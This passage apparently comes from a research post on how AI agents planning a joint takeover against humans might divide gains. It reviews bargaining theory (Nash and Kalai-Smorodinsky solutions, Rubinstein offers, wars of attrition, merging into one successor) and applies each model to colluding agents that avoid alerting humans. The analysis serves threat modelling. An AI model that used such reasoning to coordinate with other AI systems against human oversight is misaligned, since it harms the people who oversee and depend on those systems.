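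Of the two deals, the risk-dominant one is the deal for which the agents' losses from deviating alone, multiplied together, are larger. The product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for 50/50 and 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 for 90/10, so 50/50 is risk-dominant. The product for 90/10 is smaller because B would lose only 0.2 by refusing that deal. The Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing gains, compares products of the same kind.

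The products for 70/30 and 30/70 are both 0.32, so risk dominance does not distinguish between two deals that are mirror images of each other. It can also select an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose a joint move against humans would give A and B 4 each, an agent that moved alone would get 0, and an agent that stayed out would get 3 whatever the other did. Both do best if they move together, but each should move only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. Staying out is risk-dominant, with a product of 9 against 1 for moving. Harsanyi and Selten ranked an equilibrium that is better for everyone above a risk-dominant one, but this does not settle a dispute over shares, because no efficient deal is better for both agents than another.

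### Conventions that emerge from repeated play

Risk-dominant deals can also emerge among agents that hardly reason about each other. In the economist Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), a few randomly chosen agents from a large population play a game in each period. Each agent looks at a sample of what others did in the past and chooses its best reply. In many games, including coordination games, play eventually settles on one equilibrium, which becomes the convention.

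Agents also make occasional mistakes, and enough mistakes at once can move the population from one convention to another. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the conventions that are hardest to dislodge, which Young calls stochastically stable. In games with two agents and two options, these are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria.

To see why, suppose one group of agents always plays A's part in the game above, another always plays B's part, and each agent samples ten past choices by the other group. Under the 90/10 convention, an agent in the B group switches to 50/50 if its sample contains at least three mistakes. Under the 50/50 convention, an agent in the A group switches to 90/10 only if its sample contains at least four. If 1% of choices are mistakes, a sample of ten contains three or more about once in 9,000 times, and four or more about once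 in 500,000 times. The population therefore leaves 90/10 much more easily than 50/50.

Young's model of bargaining, also from 1993, allows many more divisions. Agents from two groups each name a demand. They get what they ask for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. Any division can become a convention, but the one that lasts longest is close to the Nash bargaining solution, adjusted in favour of the group that samples more past deals, because its agents need to see more mistakes before they lower their demands.

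Conventions can form like this only in a population of agents that has a long history and can bear the losses along the way. That history may have to be extremely long. If the agents in the example sampled 100 choices instead of ten, it would take 26 mistakes to upset the 90/10 convention, and the chance of that many in 100 choices is about 3 in 10^29. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a finding by Ellison that switches between conventions can take extremely long, though they can be faster if the population moves by small steps.

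The same paper cites a result by Bergin and Lipman that it describes as a kind of folk theorem. With suitable assumptions about how often agents make mistakes in different situations, any stable convention can be the one that survives in the long run. So this theory of selection also allows many outcomes, because its prediction depends on which mistakes are likely.

Young's agents are also easy to outwit because they simply reply to recent history. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, point out that a cleverer agent could gain by predicting those replies. AI agents capable of planning a joint move against humans could presumably predict them too.

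The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed that a different kind of learning could lead agents to efficient deals. Each agent starts with optimistic guesses about how the others will behave, acts on the one that would give it the highest reward if true, and moves to a less optimistic guess when that one proves wrong. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents would start by defecting, each hoping the other would cooperate, and then lower their demands until the demands were compatible. Kosoy calls the resulting outcomes haggling equilibria.

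The argument that two such agents would typically reach an efficient outcome is still informal, and efficiency is not guaranteed with three or more agents. How the agents divide the gains depends on the guesses they start with. An agent with fewer ambitious guesses concedes sooner and gets less.

### Agents that follow different norms

Developers could instead give their agents a rule for choosing among deals, but two developers might choose different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when they do. In one of the paper's games, two agents get 4 and 1 if both choose option B, 2 and 2 if both choose option S, and nothing if they choose differently.

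A welfare function is a formula that scores outcomes for the agents as a group. The sum of payoffs is higher for B (5 against 4), while the payoff of the worse-off agent is higher for S (2 against 1). The product of payoffs is 4 for both, but choosing between them with a shared toss of a fair coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. All three formulas are impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' names doesn't change the score. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have independently trained agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

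Impartiality does rule out some deals. If the two options had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would favour the second. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial welfare function would recommend the coin toss. Reasonable rules can disagree when the game is asymmetric, as real disputes between agents with different goals and resources usually would be.

The researchers used two learning methods. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish. The agent switches to the punishment policy when it detects that the other agent has departed from the welfare-maximising one. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behaviour by considering how the change will affect what the other agent learns. LOLA uses no explicit welfare function.

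One study compared games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with games that had several. One game with several was a modified Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. Their total payoff is highest if they always pick up a shared coin together, but one agent benefits more from this than the other. The other can make up some of the difference by occasionally taking a coin that only it can collect.

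In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the other games, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. The scores below are for tit-for-tat agents in the modified Coin Game. 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two welfare functions.

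| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: total payoff | Second agent: total minus a penalty for inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total minus a penalty for inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The combination that scored 0.12 failed because one agent treated some of the other's moves as cheating and punished them, even though the other was following an impartial rule. With the rules swapped, the score was 0.92, probably because the agent that benefits less from the shared coins no longer tried to make up the difference.

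The agents that accept either rule are norm-adaptive, which means they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Before such an agent punishes the other agent, it checks whether the other is following a different rule from its own list of accepted rules. If so, it picks a rule from the list again at random. In the worst combination, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second agent is norm-adaptive, and to 0.91 if the first one is.

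But others can exploit a flexible agent. If it meets an agent that accepts only the inequality-averse rule, the flexible agent follows that rule every time. A developer who expects the other side to be flexible therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and if both developers do so, the agents fail to cooperate.

Stastny and colleagues also show that this trade-off is hard to escape. When two agents follow strategies from different equilibria, neither can get more than it would in whichever of those equilibria is worse for it. For example, suppose A follows its part of a 70/30 equilibrium and B follows its part of a 30/70 one. A cannot get more than 30% of the gain against B's strategy, because otherwise it would have a reason to deviate from the 30/70 equilibrium. The same reasoning limits B to 30%, so together they waste at least 40% of the gain. An agent designed to do better than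 this against all kinds of opponents would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, so some opponents could exploit it.

This early work used small neural networks and even simpler agents, which knew each other's rewards exactly. The researchers also discarded some training runs in which agents meant to maximise the total learned the equal outcome instead. The mismatched drivers that Hammond and colleagues described in 2025 are a later example with language models, though those two agents had no conflict of interest.

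### Would similar AI agents find the same focal point?

Two models trained on much the same text, or two copies of one model, would probably find the same options salient. They might also be similarly likely to follow a cue, as people from one culture seem to be. Jackson and Xing (2014) found that Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a label that pointed to an unequal deal, while Americans responded more strongly to a label on the equal one.

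But players in the experiment by Crawford and colleagues coordinated on X fairly well until a few cents were at stake, so failing to see the same option as salient was not the main problem. Greater similarity would make it clearer to A and B which deal stands out, but B would still prefer another one.

Thinking alike can cause a clash, as when two copies of an agent both conclude "I should get the 70%". To settle who gets it, they need a difference they can both see, such as a serial number, and the copy it disfavours has to accept the smaller share. Similar training does not guarantee the same convention either. When Stastny and colleagues used LOLA to train agents on the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, separate runs settled on different outcomes, although nobody had given the agents different rules. Agents from different runs then often failed to cooperate with each other.

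Agents attempting a one-time takeover would have no chance to develop a convention by trial and error, because the first failure could alert humans or leave one agent in control. The agents might use a precedent from ordinary dealings, such as their usual way of splitting computing power. But an agent that would do better under another rule could argue that the precedent doesn't apply to a takeover.

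The danger of failure could also make the agents more willing to compromise. If each lost 5 instead of 0.1 from a mismatch, B would do better by going along once it was only about 52% sure that A would insist on 70/30. So agents that feared exposure much more than getting a small share should accept almost any cue that both could see. The players who stood to get $5 rather than $5.10 had an even lower threshold and still mismatched more often than not. But they had to choose without talking, and AI agents planning a takeover together could probably talk.

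## How bargaining rules divide the gains

Agents that can talk can also appeal to principles for dividing a gain, and economists have worked out several. If A and B accepted the same principle, they would agree on how to divide the gain.

So far, every unit of the gain has been worth the same to the agent that gets it. The principles differ most clearly when this is not so. Suppose A and B are dividing a one-off gain of 1, and A gets a share s. A's utility, or payoff, is s. B's goal has diminishing returns, and B's utility is the square root of 1 − s, so a quarter of the gain gives B half of its maximum utility. Without a deal, both get a utility of 0.

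| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Product of utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50% | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.236 |
| Nash | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 1.244 |
| Largest sum | 75% | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 1.250 |

All four divisions are efficient.

### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational bargainers should expect if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. Nash did not model offers and replies, but instead set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

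- No other available deal is better for both agents.
- If the agents' situations are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- Changing the units of one agent's utility does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, (uA − dA)(uB − dB), where u is an agent's utility from the deal and d is its utility without one.

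The worked example illustrates the proof. If we rescale the utilities so that both agents score 1 at the 66.7% division, no available deal has scores that add up to more than 2. In a larger problem where every pair of scores adding up to 2 or less is available, the agents' situations are interchangeable, so an efficient deal that treats them equally must give each a score of 1. That deal is also available in the original problem, so by the last condition it is the solution there too.

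A's share is above half because giving up some of the gain lowers B's utility by a relatively small percentage. At an even split, moving one percentage point of the gain to A raises A's utility by about 2% and lowers B's by about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. When A's share reaches 66.7%, the same move raises A's utility by 1.5% and lowers B's by 1.5%, so the product is at its maximum.

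The product rule can select a deal with a smaller total gain than another available deal. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack barter possessions, and the solution has Bill give Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, for a product of 56 and a sum of 18. When he gives it up, he gains 12 and Jack gains 5, which raises the product to 60 but lowers the sum to 17.

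The disagreement point strongly affects how the gains are divided. In the running example, where A and B each get −0.1 per period without a deal and value every unit equally, the Nash solution is an even split. If A could make 0.3 per period on its own, the two agents together would gain only 0.8 from a deal. Each would get half of that on top of its own disagreement payoff, which gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. An agent can therefore get a better deal by raising its own disagreement payoff or lowering the other's.

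### Two rival rules

Nash's last condition is the most disputed. Suppose that B can use at most a third of the gain. The Nash solution still gives B a third. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a rule that instead gives each agent the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. In the original example, that fraction is 61.8%, and B's share of the gain is 38%. When B can use only a third, its highest possible utility falls to 0.577, and its share falls to 21%.

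Their rule replaces Nash's last condition with monotonicity. This means, roughly, that if new options raise the best outcome one agent could hope for and leave the other's best unchanged, the first agent should not end up with less. According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of his conditions, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies the first three and monotonicity.

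Maximising the sum of utilities is appealing because it does the most good in total, as the agents themselves count it, but the result depends on the units used to measure each agent's utility. If both agents value every unit of the good equally, on the same scale, the sum is the same for every split, so the rule gives no answer. If B's utility were instead recorded in units half the size, B's numbers would double, and giving B everything would produce the largest sum.

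### Arguing about the rule

A wants to maximise the sum, and B wants to divide equally. Each can defend its preferred rule in good faith, so their dispute about shares becomes a dispute about rules. The rules cannot settle it neutrally. The sum rule maximises the sum and Nash's rule maximises the product, so choosing between them by either measure just picks the rule that maximises it.

Which rule each agent prefers also depends on the case. B gets more from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule than from Nash's in the original example, but less if it can use only a third of the gain. Every rule except equal division uses the agents' utilities, so B has a reason to hide its diminishing returns. If A believed that B valued every unit equally, both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give each agent 50%.

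Agents might settle on a rule because it is a focal point. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the best candidate for agents who cannot communicate, because it is simple and has more support from models of actual bargaining. Google Scholar searches also found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, though Treutlein acknowledges that this may be partly because Nash is more famous and published first.

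Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule treats agents that share a goal. Suppose three agents are dividing a gain and two of them want the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the shared goal half of the gain, while Nash's rule gives it two thirds, as if each agent had received a third. Treutlein counts this in favour of Nash's rule, but it could cause trouble if AI agents can copy themselves. Under Nash's rule, nine copies with one goal would get 90% of the gain when bargaining with a single rival, so both sides would want to make copies before bargaining.

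### Alternating offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of haggling in 1982. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) sets out a version in which two agents, A and B, divide a gain of 1, and each values every unit equally. A proposes a division. If B accepts, they carry it out and the game ends. If B rejects it, a period passes and B makes the next proposal. They keep taking turns, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts the other's proposal.

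Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. For example, if both agents insist on 70/30 forever, neither would gain by changing its strategy alone. But this equilibrium depends on each agent threatening to refuse anything less than its share, and neither would carry out that threat. If A expects 70% next period and the discount factor d is 0.9, waiting is worth only 63% now, so A should accept an offer of 65% today.

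Subgame perfection rules out such threats and leaves exactly one division. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the proposer one period later, so it will accept anything above dM and refuse anything below dm. The proposer therefore gets at least 1 − dM and at most 1 − dm. This means M − m is at most d(M − m), and because d is less than 1, M and m must be equal. The proposer's share x then satisfies x = 1 − dx, so it is 1/(1 + d).

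At a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% of the gains and the other agent gets 47.4%. They agree at once because waiting shrinks the gains and each knows exactly what the other will accept. The advantage of going first fades as the time between offers gets shorter. At a discount factor of 0.99 per round, the split is 50.3% to 49.7%, and AI agents could make offers fast enough to bring it much closer to equal. Differences in patience matter more. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets 71% when it goes first and 64% when it goes second.

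This model also gives a reason to expect the Nash solution in particular. Treutlein cites Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), who showed that if each rejection might end the talks for good, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as that risk approaches zero. In the worked example, a 10% risk of breakdown gives A 70.1% if it proposes first and 63.1% if B does. With a 1% risk, A gets 67.0% or 66.3%, close to the 66.7% it gets under the Nash solution and well away from its share under the other three rules.

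The result needs several strong assumptions, including that there are only two agents. Ray describes an argument by Herrero and Shaked that the equilibrium is no longer unique with three agents if the discount factor is above 0.5. Suppose all three expect A to get everything. If anyone, including A, proposes a different division, at least one of the two responders must be getting half or less. That responder rejects the proposal and is rewarded with the whole gain in the next round. Knowing this, nobody proposes a different division. The same threats can support many other divisions, including wasteful ones.

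The order of moves and the power to commit also affect the split. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both agents can visibly commit to a minimum share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the cost approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the agent that moves second gets the share that the first mover would get without commitment, which is 52.6% at a discount factor of 0.9.

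Rubinstein's agents also only exchange offers until they agree. Agents in a repeated game keep helping or hurting each other during the talks, and their behaviour can depend on how the talks are going. This can bring back many equilibria, including some with long delays, even when the agents know each other's preferences. But Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that some games of this kind still have a unique equilibrium with immediate agreement.

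### A small chance of stubbornness

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, showed how to get a single prediction from a repeated game. Two agents play the stage game while they bargain, and at any time they can sign an enforceable contract that fixes their payoffs from then on. If both are known to be rational, a folk theorem applies and almost any efficient division is possible. But suppose there is a tiny chance that each agent is stubborn, meaning it follows a fixed plan for what to demand and how to act until its demand is met. A rational agent can then gain by pretending to be stubborn.

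If both agents do this and their demands conflict, each waits for the other to give in. Suppose that in the running example A demands 0.5 and B demands 0.7, and both defect while they wait, so each gets −0.1 per period. A would get 0.3 by giving in, so it loses 0.4 per period by waiting. B would get 0.5 by giving in, so it loses 0.6. Each would get 0.2 more per period if the other gave in than if it gave in itself.

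Each agent must give in at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait. B loses more by waiting, so at any moment A must be 1.5 times as likely as B to give in. A's continued refusal is therefore stronger evidence of true stubbornness, and A's reputation for stubbornness grows faster than B's. In equilibrium, both agents must become certain that the other is stubborn at the same moment, which is possible only if B often gives in at the start. If each agent that makes such a demand has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being truly stubborn, B gives in immediately 90% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, B does so 99% of the time.

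So the more moderate demand usually wins. Abreu and Pearce proved that, as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, the agents' payoffs approach those of Nash bargaining with threats, a solution Nash proposed in 1953. Each agent first chooses a threat, which is what it would do without a deal, and the two then split the gain by the Nash solution relative to those threats. In the running example, both threaten to defect and the split is even. The result holds even if the agents are not especially patient, but at least one possible stubborn type on each side has to make exactly the demand and threat that this solution prescribes.

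The contracts are essential. Abreu and Pearce note that without them, folk theorems still hold even if agents may be stubborn, because an agent that admits to being rational cannot guarantee the other any particular share of future gains. They also assume that truly stubborn agents announce their plan at the start. A rational agent can make the same announcement, but no agent mistakes one stubborn plan for another.

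*Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops that last assumption and finds that almost every division is possible again. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A tough type always defects and never accepts less than 1. If this is the only kind of stubborn player, two rational players get 1 each. Wolitzky then adds a soft type that looks the same at first but may give in at any moment.

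Suppose nine in ten stubborn players are soft. If a player poses as tough, its opponent will probably take it for soft, so the opponent holds out for the full total of 2 and hopes that the player gives in. By the time the opponent is convinced that the player is tough, delay has reduced the value of the 1 that the player eventually gets to 0.1. A rational player would therefore rather admit that it is rational and accept any share worth more than 0.1. As a result, any payoff from 0.1 to 1.9 can be an equilibrium payoff, however patient the players are.

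The overall chance of meeting a stubborn player can be as small in Wolitzky's model as in Abreu and Pearce's, but the mix of stubborn types has to be very different. Wolitzky points out that a large share of them must be soft. To predict how two AI agents would divide a gain, one would need to know what kinds of stubbornness each suspects in the other.

Letting agents inspect each other's code would not obviously restore the unique prediction. Wolitzky's result still holds if stubborn players can prove that they are stubborn, because a rational player then cannot pose as one of them. A stubborn agent might be able to prove this by showing its source code.

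### What happens after a disagreement

*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) studies agents who talk at the start of every period, can pay each other, and then play the stage game. The model has no stubborn types or enforceable contracts. Nothing the agents say is binding, so in an ordinary equilibrium they could ignore the talks. Miller and Watson therefore add axioms about what the talk means. If one agent proposes a credible plan and the other accepts it, they follow it. If the talks fail, what they do next can depend on their earlier history, but not on who made the rejected offer or what it was.

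The agents know what they will get if they disagree, and they divide the gain from agreeing according to their bargaining power. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) defines this power as each agent's chance of making the offer.

These axioms make the range of stable divisions in the running example much narrower. If A and B are equally powerful and their discount factor is above about 0.93, A's average share must be between 45% and 55%. If A makes 70% of the offers, its share is between 67% and 77%. Where A's share falls within the range depends on the agents' history. If A has recently cheated, their plan if they fail to agree might be for A to cooperate for a period while B defects. Both would rather avoid this waste, so they reach a deal at once, but on worse terms for A.

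Bad outcomes after disagreement also help deter the agents from cheating. Miller and Watson's earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, compares these outcomes to strikes and lockouts. If A and B always behaved efficiently, even after talks had failed, there would be no surplus to bargain over. But because they can bargain their way out of a punishment, they have to be more patient to sustain full cooperation than under the grim trigger, which required a discount factor of only 0.54.

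Bargaining power can affect the size of the gain as well as its division. In Miller and Watson's 2023 model of an employer and a worker, a more powerful employer can take so much of the surplus by renegotiating that it cannot credibly promise a large bonus. The worker therefore puts in less effort, which leaves less for the two to share.

The theory narrows the range by taking as given the agents' relative power and what they will do if their first talks fail. Miller and Watson say this fallback has to come from outside the relationship, for instance from a social norm. Two AI agents planning something unprecedented may have no such norm, and each would want the larger say in who makes the offers.

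### Merging into one successor

AI agents might be able to cooperate by merging, which people can't do. Dai (2008), in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies, which can either trade or merge. Trading involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the managers of a large company may not serve its owners well. Dai suggested that merging could be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue both their goals.

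*Value handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's version of the idea. One superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. A war would waste resources and might destroy them both, so they merge into a single agent that values paperclips and thumbtacks in proportion to the original superintelligences' strength or chances of winning.

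Such a merger could solve the enforcement problem, because once A and B have handed everything over to a successor, neither has anything left to cheat with. They would still need to check that the successor has the goals they agreed on, and that neither has held anything back.

A natural goal for the successor is a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities. Treutlein reviews a theorem showing that the goal must have this form if the successor always respects preferences that A and B share. He also proved a related result for agents that stay separate and each use their own resources. If each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from all the agents, and the trade-offs they face are smooth, they can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

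To see why, suppose A has allocated its resources so that it could give up 1 unit of progress on its own goal to produce 2 units for B's, while B could give up 1 unit on its own goal to produce 1 for A's. If both do so, A's goal ends up where it started and B's is 1 unit better off. A gain like this is always available when the agents' trade-offs differ, as they do when the agents maximise different sums.

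But neither theorem determines the weights. In the worked example, a successor that controlled the whole gain would divide it as follows.

| Weight on A's utility / B's utility | Share of resources used for A's goal |
|---|---|
| 33 / 67 | 0% |
| 41 / 59 | 50% (equal division) |
| 45 / 55 | 61.8% (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
| 46 / 54 | 66.7% (Nash) |
| 50 / 50 | 75% (largest sum) |
| 60 / 40 | 88.9% |

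Every division the agents were arguing about corresponds to some pair of weights, so agents who argue over the weights are still arguing over the division. Small differences in the weights also change the division a lot. Raising A's weight from 41% to 50% increases its share of the resources from 50% to 75%.

Weighting the goals by each agent's chance of victory, as Alexander suggests, does not settle the division either. Suppose A would win a war with probability 60%, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost nothing. B's expected utility from fighting is then 0.4. A successor with weights of 60 and 40 would use only 11% of the resources for B's goal, which is worth 0.33 to B, so B would rather fight. If B's returns did not diminish, the successor would devote everything to A's goal. Both agents would prefer a peaceful deal that gives A between 60% and 84% of the resources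 to this war, but the odds of victory do not single out one deal in that range.

Another approach is to put both utilities on a common scale and weight them equally. Treutlein considers Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion to do this by equalising the variance of the utilities, which measures how widely each one varies across the possible outcomes. Other researchers have defended this method as giving everyone an equal say. In the worked example, equalising the variance across all possible splits would give A 62.5%, while scaling both utilities to run from 0 to 1 would give A 75%, so the agents could also disagree about which scale to use.

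Treutlein's main objection is that this method can leave an agent worse off than no deal. In one example with two agents, the default outcome gives each 0 and another gives the first agent −1 and the second 3. The two utilities already have equal variance, so the method picks the outcome with the higher sum, which is the second. The first agent would refuse to take part. Treutlein therefore recommends first using a bargaining solution to choose the division, then working out the weights from that.

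If AI agents merged, the weights would also be permanent. An agent that accepted a low weight could not ask for a better one later, since it would no longer exist as a separate party.

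## Why patience and private information delay agreement

In Rubinstein's model, bargainers agree at once, but people who negotiate over lasting arrangements often hold out for years. In Fearon's 1998 model, patience is part of the explanation, because patient agents have more to gain by waiting for a better deal.

### Holding out for the better deal

In the model, two states, A and B, choose between two deals, x and y, and then carry out the chosen deal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers x and y are the shares A would get. In the running example, x is 0.7 and y is 0.3, so A prefers x and B prefers y. Neither state can propose a deal in between.

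A and B settle the matter by a war of attrition. Each decides how long to hold out, and the first to give in accepts the other's preferred deal. Until then they do not cooperate, so A loses c1 and B loses c2 per period, both set to 0.1 here. The agents discount the future at a rate r per period. Rates of 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to discount factors of about 0.95 and 0.99.

Holding out makes sense only if the agents could enforce either deal, and here they could. At r = 0.05, an agent with a share of only 0.3 would keep the deal as long as the other could detect and respond to cheating within about seven periods. At r = 0.01, that limit rises to about 37 periods.

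A gets 0.3 per period if it gives in and −0.1 while it waits, so it loses 0.4 for each period of waiting. If B gives in, A gets 0.7 instead of 0.3 in every later period, a gain worth 0.4/r today, or 8 at r = 0.05. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for A if B gives in at a rate of at least 5% per period (0.4/8). B faces the same trade-off. In the equilibria with delay, each agent gives in at an unpredictable moment, and its rate of 5% per period leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The two rates add up to 10% per period, so a standoff lasts 10 periods on average.

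At r = 0.01, the better deal is worth 40 more than the worse one, so a rate of 1% is enough to keep each agent waiting. The average standoff then lasts 50 periods. Fearon's general formula is

expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

The delay grows as r falls because a patient agent gains more from the better deal and loses little by getting any deal later. It also grows with the gap between the deals, and shrinks as agents lose more by going without a deal.

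Patience makes the standoff last five times as long, but the agents expect to lose the same share of the gain. Each is indifferent between waiting and giving in at once, so each expects what it would get by giving in, an average of 0.3 per period. Together they expect 0.6 instead of 1, a loss of 40% of the discounted value at either rate. For any two deals in this model, the share lost is x − y.

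The 40% loss occurs in equilibria where neither agent gives in immediately. In other equilibria, one of them sometimes does. If B gives in immediately half the time, the expected loss falls to 20%, and if B always does, A gets its 0.7 without delay. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play.

Even the slowest equilibrium can produce a quick agreement if the parties lose enough while they disagree. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses five times the per-period amount in dispute for every period without a deal. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. A deadline also speeds agreement, because the better deal is worth less if the gains will soon disappear. With more than two parties, a state that holds out also risks being left out. When talks on the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany threatened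 to create a free trade area without Britain.

Fearon finds similar standoffs in diplomatic history. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued for holding on to American bargaining power because the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely. Disputes over borders and constitutions, where a settlement would last for generations, often drag on, while governments quickly agree on short-term matters such as a joint intervention in currency markets. These cases fit the model, but Fearon could measure patience only roughly, and complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements.

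### What if the agents can compromise?

Allowing only two deals is the model's biggest weakness, especially for AI agents that could draft a compromise in moments. Even if 70/30 and 30/70 were the only options, A and B could toss a fair coin and expect 0.5 each, which is better than the 0.3 they expect from a standoff. Fearon defends the restriction partly on the grounds that leaders must work to win support at home for each new offer, but accepts that states can usually agree on a deal in between. When bargainers can make any offer and know each other's preferences, models typically predict immediate agreement at any discount rate.

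Fearon reports that the theory makes no clear prediction when bargainers have private information. The Coase conjecture holds that bargainers will agree at once as their losses from delay approach zero. It is true under fairly restrictive conditions, including that one side makes all the offers and only the other side has private information. When both sides make offers, the delay in some equilibria instead grows without limit as the agents become more patient. This is because a tough agent proves its toughness by waiting, and the less it loses from delay, the longer it has to wait.

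Fearon also analyzed a version of the war of attrition in which each side knows only its own cost of going without a deal. The two agents dispute the whole gain of 1, and each agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2 per period. An agent with a cost of 2 gives in at once. At r = 0.05, an agent with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 8 periods, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 34. At r = 0.01, they hold out five times as long. The agent with the lower cost wins, but neither agent knows in advance whose cost is lower.

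### Bluffs and risky demands

War raises the same puzzle as a long standoff, since both sides would do better to agree on the likely result and avoid the losses from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), also by Fearon, argues that essentially only two mechanisms explain why rational leaders fail to find such a bargain. One is that states may be unable to commit to a deal, for example because power is shifting. The other is that they have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

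To illustrate the second mechanism, suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. The winner of a fight takes everything, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B knows whether it is weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. A knows only that B has a 30% chance of being strong. Fighting is worth 0.1 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong B, and either will accept an offer worth at least that much.

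A can demand 0.5, which B accepts whether it is weak or strong, or 0.9, which only a weak B accepts. A strong B responds to the higher demand by fighting, which gives A an expected 0.3. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives A an expected 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, more than the 0.5 it would get from the lower demand, so A should demand 0.9 even though this leads to a fight 30% of the time. Whenever they do fight, any deal that gave B between 0.5 and 0.7 would have been at least as good for both of them.

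B cannot avoid the fight just by saying it is strong. If A believed this claim, a weak B would make it too, to get 0.5 instead of 0.1.

Better negotiating procedures can reduce such failures but often cannot eliminate them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who might value it more. Each knows only their own valuation, both are free to walk away, and no outsider subsidises the trade. If their ranges of possible valuations overlap and have no gaps, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then. The seller has a reason to overstate their valuation and the buyer to understate theirs, and paying them enough to be honest would cost more than the gains from trade.

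Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. In one procedure that achieves this, each side names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. If A has computing power that is worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, A asks for 0.58 and B bids 0.55, so they miss a trade that would have helped both. Overall, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the potential gain.

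Later work also suggests that private information may do limited damage. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility result depends on how the buyer and seller value money, and that the two can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that trading at a fixed price can lose at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation.

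### Disclosing secrets conditionally

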